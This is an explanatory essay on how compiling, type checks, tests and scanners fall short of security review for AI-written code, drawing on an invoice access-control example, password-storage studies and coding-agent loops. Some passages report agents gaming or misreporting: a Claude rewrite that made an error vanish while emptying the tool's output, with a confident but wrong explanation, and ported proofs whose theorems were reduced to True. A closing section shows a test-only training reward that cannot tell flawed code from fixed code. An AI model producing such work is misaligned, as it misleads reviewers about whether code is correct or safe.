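# Writing code until it compiles: the developer habit and the security review of AI-written software

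## What a successful compile tells a reviewer

A compiler translates source code, the text a programmer writes, into a form a machine can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and prints an error message for each fault it finds. The programmer changes the code and runs the compiler again until the messages stop. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing or reveal one customer's data to another.

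A stopping rule is the condition under which a developer treats the work as finished. "Until it compiles" is shorthand for several such rules, which are to stop when the error message disappears, when the demo works, or when the tests pass. Most studies of the habit observe developers stopping when the code works, which is a stricter condition than compiling. But code can meet any of these conditions and still contain a fault that nobody has tried to trigger.

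Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a growing share of code. They often work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands, read the results and try again. Some people practise vibe coding, which means building software by prompting a model and accepting its code with little or no reading. In most teams, a reviewer receives the code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to check before they are merged into the shared code. tomassetti.me's *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* gives a hypothetical example in which twenty lines of prompt become five thousand lines of code, far more than anyone can read at the speed a model writes. A reviewer who can't keep up will rely on automatic checks, so it matters what each check can establish.

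### A function that returns invoices

The TypeScript function below is part of a web application that stores invoices for many customers. It handles requests for addresses such as `/invoices/1041`.

```ts
app.get("/invoices/:id", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const id: number = Number(req.params.id);
  const invoice: Invoice | null = await db.findInvoice(id);
  if (invoice === null) {
    res.status(404).send("No such invoice");
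    return;
  }
  res.json(invoice);
});
```

`requireLogin` blocks anyone who has not logged in. The rest of the code reads the invoice number from the address, looks it up in the database, and returns the invoice, or "No such invoice" if there is none. Alice, who owns invoice 1041, logs in and gets it. Bob, a different customer, logs in to his own account, types 1041 into the address, and gets Alice's invoice.

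*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) introduces this kind of flaw with almost the same function, as does MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. In MITRE's version, the web page shows each customer only their own invoices, but the developer did not consider that a request could come from outside that list. The flaw is called insecure direct object reference or broken object-level authorization, and it is a type of broken access control. In November 2025, a broken access control flaw in OpenReview, a platform for scientific peer review, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 conference submissions.

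### The chain of checks

A change commonly goes through a compiler, a type check, tests, a static analyser and a human review. The compiler accepts the invoice function because every bracket closes and every name refers to something that exists. The type check confirms that the code uses each value in a way its declared type allows, and in TypeScript the compiler performs it in the same run. Here it confirms that `id` is a number and that `findInvoice` takes a number. Alice's and Bob's invoices both have the type `Invoice`, so sending the wrong one is not a type error.

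The developer has also written a test, "the owner can fetch the invoice", which logs in as Alice, requests 1041 and compares the reply with the stored invoice. The test correctly passes because the function works for Alice. This is functional correctness, meaning that the program does what its developer asked for on the inputs the developer had in mind.

A static analyser, or scanner, searches code for known flaw patterns without running it. Scanners can do well on SQL injection, in which text from a request alters a database command. That flaw looks the same in every application, so one rule per language can describe it. The invoice flaw doesn't follow a fixed pattern because, as Duarte and colleagues point out, the identical function would be correct in an application where invoices are shared documents. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) defines the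 flaw as a mismatch between the code's access decisions and the policy its designers intended, which is often only implicit in the application. A scanner is given the code but no statement of that policy.

Duarte and colleagues ran two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 publicly disclosed access-control flaws in 25 open-source projects. Neither scanner found any of the flaws, although Semgrep produced 6,398 findings. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, collected 69 pairs of functions, each pair consisting of a vulnerable version and its repair. CodeQL flagged none of the vulnerable versions in the languages they ran it on. Semgrep flagged 17.1% of the vulnerable versions and 16.2% of the repaired ones, so its warnings barely help a reviewer tell the two apart. MITRE rates automated static analysis as highly effective against this weakness, which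 seems too generous given these results. The rating may be partly excusable, since CodeQL does have a query for the flaw in C#, the language of MITRE's example.

A second test would have caught the flaw. In this negative test, Bob requests Alice's invoice, and the test passes only if the application refuses him. *AuthProbe* (2026) describes an earlier tool, AuthScope, that automates this kind of test for mobile applications by putting one user's identifier into another user's session. A human reviewer could also have caught the flaw by asking whose invoice it is. Either way, someone has to supply the rule that an invoice belongs to one account, because nothing in the function indicates it.

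Language models can recover such rules from the surrounding code, at least when someone directs the search. When Duarte and colleagues had an agent search whole projects on its own, it found 3 of the 30 flaws. The same model found 19 when their system had it examine each application one address at a time and write down what each address should guarantee before looking for a violation.

The repair itself is one extra condition, which compares the invoice's account with the account that the login step recorded for the caller:

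```ts
  if (invoice === null || invoice.accountId !== res.locals.accountId) {
```

Bob now gets the same "No such invoice" as someone who types a number that does not exist.

### One request and every request

More tests like the developer's first one would not have helped. Let $f(u,r)$ stand for the reply when user $u$ requests invoice $r$, and let $\text{permitted}(u,r)$, a notation Duarte and colleagues use, mean that $u$ may see $r$. A test suite is a finite list $T$ of pairs that a developer chose. When it passes, it establishes

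$$\forall (u,r) \in T:\quad f(u,r) = \text{expected}(u,r)$$

In words: for every pair on the list, the reply was the expected one. A security requirement is a statement of what must never happen, even when someone chooses the input in order to cause it. For the invoices it reads

$$\forall u\;\forall r:\quad f(u,r)\ \text{contains invoice}\ r \;\Rightarrow\; \text{permitted}(u,r)$$

In words: whoever asks, and whichever invoice they ask for, the function sends it only if that person may see it.

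Suppose the application has 1,000 customers with ten invoices each. That makes 10,000 invoices and ten million pairs of customer and invoice, of which only the 10,000 that match a customer with their own invoice are permitted. A developer could test all 10,000 permitted pairs, and every test would pass, because the function is functionally correct for the requests it is meant to serve. It would still give the wrong reply on the other 9,990,000 pairs, and an attacker can choose any of them. This flaw is a vulnerability because it lets someone break a security requirement, and no test of permitted requests can reveal it.

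Testing all ten million pairs is impractical, and new customers would add more the next day. An argument from the code can cover them all: if every path to the line that sends the invoice goes through the comparison of accounts, no forbidden pair can reach that line. Yang and colleagues define authorization as a check on every path through the function, made before the access takes effect. The check must apply to the logged-in caller and the object in question, end the request when it fails, and be strong enough for the operation (permission to read does not justify a deletion).

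Each of those conditions matters because flawed functions often do check something. Yang and colleagues found 112 previously unknown access-control flaws in popular open-source applications, and in most cases the code contained some kind of check. In one business-intelligence platform, the code that deletes an access token (a credential that lets a script act as a user) first called a permission library to check whether the caller could delete it. But the code described the token using the caller's identity, so the library approved every caller. When they gave a language model this code and asked whether it restricted the deletion, the model cited the useless check.

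### How much "it compiles" can mean

A successful compile still has some value to a reviewer, and in some languages it has a great deal. A C program can compile and still use memory that it has already given back, or change the same data from two places at once. The language then sets no limit on what happens next, which programmers call undefined behaviour, and attackers exploit it. Rust is a newer language for the same kind of low-level software. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and when one part can change a value, no other part can hold a reference to it. According to *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025), these restrictions prevent data races, use-after-free and double-free errors, while protection against reading outside a block of memory relies partly on checks made while the program runs.

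*Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems* (2024) states the resulting guarantee: a program that compiles and contains no unsafe code will not show undefined behaviour. (Unsafe code is code that the programmer has explicitly marked to allow a few operations the compiler cannot verify.) Like the invoice requirement, this guarantee covers every input, including hostile ones, which no finite list of tests could do. It assumes that the compiler itself is sound, as *A Trace-based Approach for Code Safety Analysis* (2025) makes explicit.

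The practical effect seems to be very large. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust in Google's Android system, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is rough because it is based on one flaw in roughly five million lines, and the team fixed that flaw before release. But even if ten more flaws remain undiscovered, the C and C++ rate would be over 400 times the Rust rate. The known flaw was in unsafe code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust.

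The guarantee covers only memory errors and related errors. Rust's documentation counts overflowing an integer and deleting the production database as "safe" in this technical sense. Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* adds that programs can depend on logical constraints that can't be checked at compile time or run time. If someone rewrote the invoice function in safe Rust, it would compile and give Bob Alice's invoice without any memory error.

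Programmers can sometimes use types to enforce part of a security requirement. If the database module offered only `findInvoice(accountId, id)`, the invoice function as written would not compile, because it supplies no account. This would help, but the compiler would also accept an account number that Bob had typed into his request. Yang and colleagues attribute 12 of their 112 flaws to this sort of mistake, in which the program checks an identity that the client chose.

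Compilers have bugs of their own, and Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, describes an attempt to rule them out with CompCert, a C compiler that comes with a machine-checked proof. The proof concerns semantic preservation, meaning that translation keeps the program's meaning. For a source program $S$, its compiled form $C$ and any observable behaviour $B$, one version of the property reads

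$$\text{if } S \text{ is safe, then}\quad \forall B:\; C \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; S \Downarrow B$$

If the source program cannot go wrong, the compiled program does only what the source program allows. The proof appears to help in practice. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) cites studies that put CompCert's rate of bugs orders of magnitude below that of usual compilers. But the property relates the compiled program only to its source, not to what the programmer wanted, so even a perfect compiler would preserve the invoice leak. If the source meets a specification, the compiled code does too, but showing that the source meets it is a separate job.

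Even when a compiler checks mathematical proofs, a successful build does not show that the theorems state what was intended. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes using coding agents to port CompCert to Lean, a language whose compiler also checks proofs. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and the builds succeeded. Separate agents then compared the translation with the original and found 1,091 theorem statements reduced to `True`, which is trivial to prove and has no content about compilers. The project repaired them before the main proof work began.

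### Translating a program and guessing at a request

A compiler must preserve the meaning of the program it is given, but a language model usually starts from a request in ordinary language and has to infer what the person wants. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example "fix the authentication bug", which doesn't specify the bug or the security properties that must survive the fix. "Return an invoice by its number" doesn't specify who may see the invoice, so the flawed function is a reasonable response to it. This difference weakens the analogy behind some people's expectation that hardly anyone will read model-written code, just as hardly anyone reads the machine code that a compiler produces. *I still care about the code* (2025) reports a new wave of this opinion since the coining of "vibe coding", and disagrees with it.

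Someone can check a compiler's output against an exact input, but a model working from a prompt has no such input. This difference probably matters more than determinism, which Trail of Bits stresses most because the same prompt can produce different code each time. A model that gave identical code on every run would still be guessing about the invoices, and Leroy's definition lets a compiler choose among several allowed behaviours.

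In an example from Trail of Bits, three leading models translated a C function that adds one to an integer into Python in the obvious way. The firm objects that adding one to the largest C integer is undefined, while Python returns a bigger number. By Leroy's definition the translation is correct, because the two versions agree wherever the C version has a defined result. It would be wrong only if the original developer had relied on what a particular compiler did on overflow, and the code doesn't show whether they did.

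A case from the firm's own work is more worrying. A developer ran Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that detects copied code, and it crashed with an error message. The developer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that calls itself, rewrote the function and submitted a pull request with a detailed explanation. The reviewer found the explanation plausible, ran the new version and saw no crash. But Vendetect's output was now empty, and its tests failed. The real cause was two files in the developer's project whose names differed only in capitalisation. The file system on a Mac treats such names as the same by default. The rewrite met the rule "until the error message goes". Requiring the tests to pass would have stopped this pull request, though not the invoice function.

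## When developers consider their work finished

A developer who stores passwords badly gets no error message. If the code that registers a new user saves the password in plaintext, exactly as the user typed it, registration and login still work, but anyone who steals the database can read every password. Password storage is therefore a good task for studying when developers consider their work finished. Since 2017, researchers at German universities have given versions of this task to students, freelancers and company developers, at first without AI assistants and later with them. Only one episode, in which students ran into import errors, comes close to showing developers who stop when the code compiles rather than when it works.

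### How to store a password, and how to score it

A safe design stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the website hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing a list of common ones and looking for matches. One pass through the list tests every account, because users with the same password have the same hash.

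A salt removes this shortcut. It is a random value that the website creates for each account, mixes into the hash and stores next to it, so the thief has to go through the whole list again for every account. Repeating the hash function many times also makes each guess slower. For $n$ accounts, $g$ guesses and $k$ repetitions, the number of hashes the thief must compute is

$$g\ \text{(no salt)},\qquad n \cdot g\ \text{(salt)},\qquad n \cdot g \cdot k\ \text{(salt and repetition)}$$

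An attacker testing a million guesses against 1,000 accounts must compute a million hashes if the passwords are unsalted, and a billion if each has its own salt. Repeating each salted hash 1,024 times raises the total to about a trillion.

MD5 and SHA-256 are fast hash functions, which is a disadvantage here. Bcrypt and PBKDF2 are deliberately slow functions for passwords, and common bcrypt libraries create the salt automatically. In Java, the worst solution and a good one can differ by a single call:

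```java
user.setPassword(password);
user.setPassword(BCrypt.hashpw(password, BCrypt.gensalt()));
```

The first line stores the password in plaintext, and the second stores a salted bcrypt hash of it. Both compile and let the user register, but the second needs a library that does not come with Java.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, introduced the score that the later experiments also use. It runs from 0 to 7:

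| Property of the stored password | Points |
|---|---|
| The code hashes it | 1 |
| The code salts it | 1 |
| The hash is at least 160 bits long | 1 |
| The function repeats often enough (1,024 times for bcrypt, 10,000 for PBKDF2, with half a point for 1,000) | up to 1 |
| The salt is random | 1 |
| The salt is at least 32 bits long | 1 |
| The function is memory-hard, so each guess needs a lot of memory as well as time | 1 |

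Six points correspond to good industry practice, and the seventh requires a function such as Argon2. The scale can mislead because it gives every property about the same weight. A single round of SHA-256 with a good salt earns 5 points and bcrypt earns 6, although each guess against bcrypt takes about a thousand times as much computation, counting only the number of repetitions.

### Developers with and without a security instruction

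In the 2017 laboratory experiment, 20 computer science students from the University of Bonn had up to eight hours, including the survey and interview, to finish the registration feature of a social network in Java. The web pages and database code were already in place. The researchers told ten of the students that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. They told the other ten its real subject and instructed them to store the passwords securely.

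Seven of the ten students without the instruction got the storage working, and none of the ten protected the passwords. Of the ten with the instruction, seven hashed the passwords and four scored 6, although one of those four didn't get the storage working.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this difference. In interviews after the task, nine of the ten uninstructed students showed at least a basic understanding of hashing, and five could explain both hashing and salting in some depth. In an earlier pilot, some students finished the task and then went back to add secure storage after seeing questions about it in the closing questionnaire. They evidently knew how to add it but had not thought the task called for it.

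Knowledge was also a poor predictor of scores among the students who did try. One instructed student could not explain hashing or salting correctly but scored 6, because Spring, one of the two frameworks in the study, has a ready-made function for storing passwords. Another explained both well but used unsalted MD5 and scored 1.

When asked for their reasons, most of the uninstructed students said the task had not required security. Some expected that at a company, a supervisor or an expert would ask for it. One instructed student gave "I'm lazy" as the reason for storing plaintext anyway.

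For *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) then enlarged the sample to 40 students. Two of the 20 uninstructed students attempted a secure solution, but both gave up and handed in insecure code. Of the 20 instructed students, 14 attempted a secure solution.

One objection to the student study is that no real passwords were at risk. Of the 28 students whose solutions were not secure, 15 said they would have written a secure one for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration code of a photo-sharing site and revealed the study only after the work was done. They left one freelancer out of the statistics because that person had suspected a study.

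The freelancers behaved much like the students. In their first submissions, 4 of the 21 who were given no security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 13 of the 21 who were given one. Any hashing counted, however weak. Of those 13, five scored 6, and another five scored only 1 because they used plain MD5.

When freelancers delivered code that stored the password in plaintext, the researchers, posing as the client, asked them to store it securely. This happened with 18 people, 15 of whom had received no instruction to do so at the start. One replaced plaintext with bcrypt in four minutes and went from 0 to 6 points. Another called the request "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. For these two, at least, the extra work can't have been what kept them from protecting the password in their first submission.

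The request did not always help, because some freelancers misunderstood what protects a password. Eight used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Six used encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse, and most of them built the key from the website's name. By the end, 11 of the 43 had reached 6 points.

Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith also ran the experiment with developers employed by companies, and describe the results in *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (2022). These developers chose more secure storage than the students or freelancers had, but they also did better when given an instruction. In a related experiment, 44 freelancers reviewed working code that stored passwords insecurely, and the instruction made a similar difference. The habit therefore seems to affect people who check code as well as people who write it.

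### The same task with AI assistants

By 2023, a developer who knew nothing about password storage could ask ChatGPT for help. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the task with 21 students in a laboratory in 2023 and with 80 freelancers online in 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no extra instruction, the second had to use an AI tool of their choice, the third had to store the password securely, and the fourth had to do both. The first and third groups could also use AI if they wanted.

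As in 2019, the researchers sent a reminder about security to each freelancer who first submitted plaintext, so there are two scores for each group of 20:

| Instruction | Mean score, first submission | Plaintext first submissions | Mean score, final submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 | 5.2 |
| Use AI | 0.3 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 | 3.9 |

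Of the 80 freelancers, 41 first submitted plaintext, and 32 of those had been told nothing about security. On first submissions, both groups with the security instruction scored significantly higher than both groups without it. The groups told to use AI averaged lower than the groups that weren't, both without the security instruction (0.3 against 1.3) and with it (3.3 against 4.0), but neither difference was statistically significant. The averages also hide a sharp split in the group without instructions, where four people scored 6 on their first attempt and all the other working submissions scored 0.

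Among freelancers who received no security instruction and delivered working password storage, 3 of the 20 who reported using an AI assistant had hashed the passwords, as had 3 of the 18 who reported using none. When nobody had asked for security, access to an assistant made almost no difference, even though it could have written the secure version in seconds.

Of the 15 people in the group without instructions whose code stored passwords in plaintext, nine went from 0 to 6 points after a single reminder. Across all four groups, six people left their code unchanged. They had used Base64, and most of them believed that it, or the database, already protected the passwords.

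AI assistants did improve some things. In the laboratory, 7 of the 10 students who had to use AI got the storage working, compared with 1 of the other 11. Four of the five students with both instructions delivered storage that worked and hashed the passwords. Two of them had not known what salting was, but the code they copied from ChatGPT salted the passwords. The only student to score 7 combined advice from Microsoft Copilot, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the security organisation OWASP, but already knew to look for hashing and salting.

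Among the freelancers given both instructions, all 13 who used AI hashed the passwords at once, while 6 of the 7 who did not use it submitted plaintext. Yardim and colleagues found this difference significant and conclude that AI strengthens the effect of a security instruction. However, the freelancers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI. Someone who ignored it may well have ignored the security instruction too, or may not have read the task carefully.

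The group that received only the security instruction provides a partial check, because its members could choose not to use AI without disobeying an instruction. The 11 who used AI averaged 4.2 points on their first submissions, and the 9 who didn't averaged 3.7. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. AI probably helps people who are already trying to store a password securely, but by less than the comparison of 13 and 7 suggests.

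Yardim and colleagues also say AI is why their freelancers scored higher than those in the 2019 study. This comparison is even weaker, because the two studies hired people on different platforms and in different years, and three of the four freelancers who scored 6 without any instruction had not used AI.

### An import error and an ignored suggestion

The screen recordings from the laboratory show how students came to leave security out of their code. Two of the students given both instructions asked ChatGPT how to hash a password, and it recommended bcrypt to each of them. To use bcrypt, they had to add an outside library to the project. According to Yardim and colleagues, the recordings show students trying to import such libraries, getting import or configuration errors, and giving up.

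One of the two asked whether the same thing was possible in pure Java, without external libraries. ChatGPT supplied code that used SHA-256 with a salt, and the student pasted it in and scored 5. The other wrote, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT again supplied SHA-256, but without a salt, and the student scored 2. ChatGPT's first answer to this student had included the salt and the repetitions, but its answer to the narrower question left out both.

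The task did not forbid libraries, and another student in the same group successfully imported bcrypt and scored 6. The researchers considered whether students thought libraries were forbidden, but concluded from the recordings that they more likely didn't use them because they had trouble importing them.

This is the closest the experiments come to literally "writing code until it compiles." When a Java program refers to a library that the compiler cannot find, the compiler reports an error and rejects the program. A developer can clear the error by installing the library or by deleting the code that needs it. Either way, the program compiles and the registration form works, so neither compiling the program nor trying the form reveals that deleting the code weakened the protection. A reviewer who saw only the final code would find a plausible call to a hash function and no trace of the better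 one that the developer deleted.

The other episode involved no error. A student who had to use AI, but had no security instruction, asked ChatGPT about password validation. ChatGPT mentioned bcrypt in the middle of several suggestions for making the feature work. The student adopted every suggestion except bcrypt, stored the password in plaintext, and later said that security had not come to mind. Yardim and colleagues infer that the student read the advice and decided against it. That is possible, but the student may also have been looking only for what would make the form work and skipped the rest without deciding anything.

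Similarly, when ChatGPT recommended hashing and salting in reply to a question about something else, a student with both instructions kept trying to make the storage work, but never succeeded. Two students with only the security instruction said they had not addressed security because they never reached a working solution. People who leave security until the feature works can run out of time if the feature is hard.

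General distrust of AI did not protect the students. Fourteen of the 21 said they did not trust its suggestions about security, but only two checked each piece of code before using it. The paper's title comes from a student who had avoided AI during the study but would otherwise have used it. The student reasoned that if the code didn't work before, "the AI tool can't make it any worse", which is true if code is judged only by whether it works.

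Research on compiler errors has had little to do with security. In 2006, Matthew Jadud published a way of scoring how much beginners struggle with errors from one compilation to the next. In 2014, Seo and colleagues studied 26.6 million builds at Google to see which errors were common and how much effort developers needed to resolve them. In a 2017 laboratory study, Barik and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 56 students fixing faults in Java code and found that they spent between 13% and 25% of their time reading error messages. None of the three studies measured whether the repaired code was secure, and there seems to be no good estimate of how often developers remove a protection to get rid of an error.

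### How far the password experiments reach

The finding that an explicit instruction matters is fairly secure, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random and it had a large effect on students and freelancers, both before and after AI assistants became common. Artificial settings are also much less of a concern than they were. After the 2019 experiment, the researchers hired freelancers for the same work but told them it was a study, and Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith report that the earlier deception had made no significant difference.

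People's accounts of their own behaviour are much less reliable. In the 2026 study, 31 of the 40 freelancers with a security instruction said they would have stored the passwords securely without it. Of the 40 without the instruction, 6 stored them securely in their first submission. A team that asks its developers whether they normally take care of security will probably get far too favourable an answer.

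The results on AI are less certain. The data come from 2023 and 2024, when most participants copied code from a chat window. A coding agent that can install libraries might get past the import errors that stopped these students, and newer models may add hashing without being asked. The laboratory groups had only five or six students each, and the group given only the security instruction also had the least experience with the tools. Some students suspected that AI was not allowed, and one tried to use ChatGPT on a personal tablet. Other trials of AI assistants have had mixed results.

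Password storage is also only one task, and in some ways an easy one. The secure solution is the same for almost every website, any security guide describes it, and a library can provide it in one call. The invoice function from the previous section has no standard fix, because each application has its own rule about who may see an invoice. A developer told to "store the password securely" knows what to protect, but one told to "make the invoice page secure" would have to work out what the danger is. The password results may therefore overstate how much a short instruction would help with other tasks.

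### Habit, ignorance, missing requirements and incentives

Developers who stop when the feature works may do so out of habit, because they don't know how to do better, because nobody asked them for more, or because they have no reason to spend the extra time. The password experiments most strongly support the explanation that nobody asked for more, since adding one sentence to the task changed the results so much.

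That evidence does not rule out habit. On a task that doesn't mention security, someone who always puts function first will behave exactly like someone who carefully delivers what the task asks for. The people who had the instruction and still submitted plaintext are more useful cases, because a missing requirement can't explain their submissions. They were 3 of the 10 students in 2017 and 9 of the 40 freelancers in 2024. Habit may explain some of these cases, but misunderstanding explains others, including three freelancers who had both instructions and believed their plaintext submissions were secure.

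Money seems to play a smaller part, although the evidence is thin. The 2019 study offered some freelancers €100 and others €200. In their first submissions, 6 of the 20 paid €100 and 11 of the 22 paid €200 used some hashing, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of this size. Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted it for €100 and 14 of 20 accepted it for €200. One freelancer who received the later request for secure storage asked for another €20, so at least some developers treat security as additional work that they charge for.

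The Build It, Break It, Fix It programming contest gives developers both a requirement and an incentive to write secure code. Teams have just under two weeks to write a program to a specification, and they earn points for correctness and speed. Rival teams then read the code and try to attack it, and the builders lose points for each successful attack. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) examined 94 of these projects in *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests*. Most teams were made up of experienced programmers, and many had just completed a 24-week series of cybersecurity courses.

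The teams still produced 182 vulnerabilities, which Votipka and colleagues sorted by cause. In 72 cases the team left out a necessary protection, and in 71 it included one but misunderstood how it works. The other 39 were mistakes by teams that appeared to know what they were doing. One team, for example, wrote its access-control check in four places, discovered that the check was wrong, and corrected it in only one.

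Votipka and colleagues conclude that the flaws came mostly from misunderstanding security. Misunderstood protections make up only 39% of their total, so the conclusion depends on also counting some of the 72 omissions as failures of understanding. In 49 of these, the specification implied the missing protection but did not state it. For example, one task was to keep a log secret and safe from alteration. Many programmers would see that secrecy requires encryption, but fewer would see that encryption alone does not reveal tampering and that a separate integrity check is necessary. Counting the 49 cases as failures of understanding seems fair, and it raises the share to 66%.

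The remaining 23 omissions, 13% of all the flaws, involved protections that were obviously needed. These fairly rare omissions are the closest match to the plaintext passwords. Developers who know that security counts and that someone will attack their code seldom forget security altogether. They go wrong in working out what an attacker could do and in using the tools correctly. One team chose a database library that encrypts data and detects tampering automatically, then switched off the detection.

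Better training may not solve this. Votipka and colleagues found no link between the number of flaws and a team's earlier security training or years of experience. The cybersecurity courses had covered every protection the contest required, yet most of the teams that had taken them still got the less obvious protections wrong. The contest tasks relied heavily on cryptography, which is especially easy to misunderstand, so the proportions could differ for ordinary business software.

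The cause of a flaw also affects how easily a reviewer can find it. Votipka and colleagues rated most omissions as easy to spot, because a reviewer who knows that a protection should be there can check for it. They rated misunderstood protections as harder, because the reviewer has to work out what the developer was trying to do and know the method well enough to see the error. Plaintext passwords are easy to spot if the reviewer thinks to look for them. The student's unsalted SHA-256 is harder, because the code does hash the password and the reviewer has to know why that is not enough.

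## How coding agents work until the checks pass

The students who ran into import errors had to decide for themselves what to do about each message. A coding agent goes through the same cycle of error and edit automatically, sometimes dozens of times for one request. The code it produces depends on what the messages contain, when the agent stops, and what its training rewarded.

### The loop, step by step

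An agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is an ordinary program that runs commands on the model's behalf. The model itself only takes in text and returns text. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, sets out the loop as a short algorithm, which in outline is:

```text
history = [task]
repeat:
    response = model(history)
    append response to history
    if response has no tool call:
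        return response
    append the output of each tool call to history
```

A tool call is a request to the harness, for example to edit a file or run the compiler. The loop ends when the model returns a response without a tool call. The loop doesn't require the code to compile or any test to pass, so unless someone builds another condition into the harness, when it ends depends on what the model has learned about when to stop.

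Suppose a developer asks an agent to "return an invoice by its number", and the agent writes the invoice function from the first section. New information can enter at each step, and so can a security requirement, but only if someone has put it there:

| Step | What enters the history | How security could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the task | The request and any standing instructions | A sentence stating that customers may see only their own invoices |
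| Read and write code | The files the agent chooses to open | Neighbouring functions that already compare accounts |
| Compile | Error messages, or nothing | A `findInvoice` that requires an account number |
| Run the tests | Failing tests and the values they received | A negative test in which Bob requests Alice's invoice |
| Edit | The new version of the code | Only through what the history already contains |
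| Stop | Nothing | A harness that refuses to finish before a review |

In a plausible run, the agent first passes the invoice number to `findInvoice` as text. The compiler reports that the function takes a number, so the agent adds the conversion. The code then compiles, the test that logs in as Alice passes, and the agent writes a summary and stops. Both checks worked correctly, but nothing about Bob entered the history, and more rounds with the same compiler and test would not have added it.

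The compile step can enforce more security than it usually does. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent acts by writing small Scala programs, and the compiler checks each program before any of it runs. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the surrounding program needs a number. The compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. An optional further check lets code open a file or use the network only if the surrounding program has given it a value that grants that permission. This limits the damage even when a hostile web page has influenced the model. If the permission covered the entire database, though, the check would not establish who owns each invoice.

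### What access to a compiler changes

In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) tested the literal version of "writing code until it compiles". They gave 16 models 699 small programming tasks in C. Each model first attempted each task once. It then worked in a loop that returned any compiler error to it and ended at the first clean compile or after five rounds.

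The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. For the largest model, Llama 3.3, it rose from 92.0% to 99.9%. On the tasks where the compiler helped most, the number of erroneous solutions fell from 948 to 334. Syntax errors fell by about 75%, and undefined references, mostly caused by a missing main function, fell by 87%. Programs in the wrong language fell by only 44%, probably because a C compiler given Python code prints confusing errors that don't mention Python.

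An erroneous solution here is one that did not compile, so the drop from 948 to 334 is weak evidence of whether the programs did what the tasks asked. Kjellberg and colleagues checked that by hand for three tasks, covering 48 programs written without the compiler and 48 with it. The number of incorrect programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of correct ones rose only from 12 to 16. The middle category, programs that made a real attempt at the task but lacked something crucial, grew by eight. Three tasks are too few to give a reliable rate. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect from a loop that stops at the first clean compile, which turns some visible failures into working programs and others into less visible failures.

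Agents with more freedom sometimes stop before the code compiles. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on software tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. The agents could run a compiler whenever they chose. Depending on the model, 24–37% of the attempts that produced a final patch introduced at least one compiler error along the way, and 30–74% of those still had compiler errors in the final patch. In 17–38% of the attempts that ended with errors, the agent had never compiled an affected file after breaking it.

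Multiplying these ranges puts the share of all final patches that did not compile at roughly 7% to 27%, and the share containing an error the agent had never checked for at roughly 1% to 10%. So in most of the failed attempts, the agent had compiled the files it broke and presumably had the error messages in its history when it stopped.

More than half of the repairs changed five lines or fewer, yet the average repair used between 1,900 and 11,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), depending on the model. Trellis, the system that Du and colleagues built in response, compiles code while the model is still writing it and restarts the model from a point before the error, so the agent gets the same compiler information sooner. It raised the share of patches that compiled by up to 13% and the share that passed the tests by up to 11%.

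The strongest commercial models probably leave broken builds behind less often than these three, but early stopping has not disappeared. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026, still has a section for developers who see a turn end before the work is done.

### A reward that depends only on tests

Developers of coding models train them partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Gui describes how a typical coding task comes about. Someone takes a bug that a public project has already fixed, resets the project to the moment before the fix, and gives the agent the bug report. Hidden tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it, then score the agent's work. For a program $P$ and a set of tests $T$, the simplest version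 of the reward is

$$R(P)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P \text{ passes every test in } T\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In words: the attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and nothing if any of them fails.

Let $T$ contain three tests of the invoice function. Alice requests invoice 1041 and gets it, Alice requests a number that does not exist and gets "No such invoice", and a visitor who has not logged in gets nothing. Let $P_1$ be the original function and $P_2$ the repaired one, which compares the accounts. Both pass all three tests, so

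$$R(P_1)=R(P_2)=1$$

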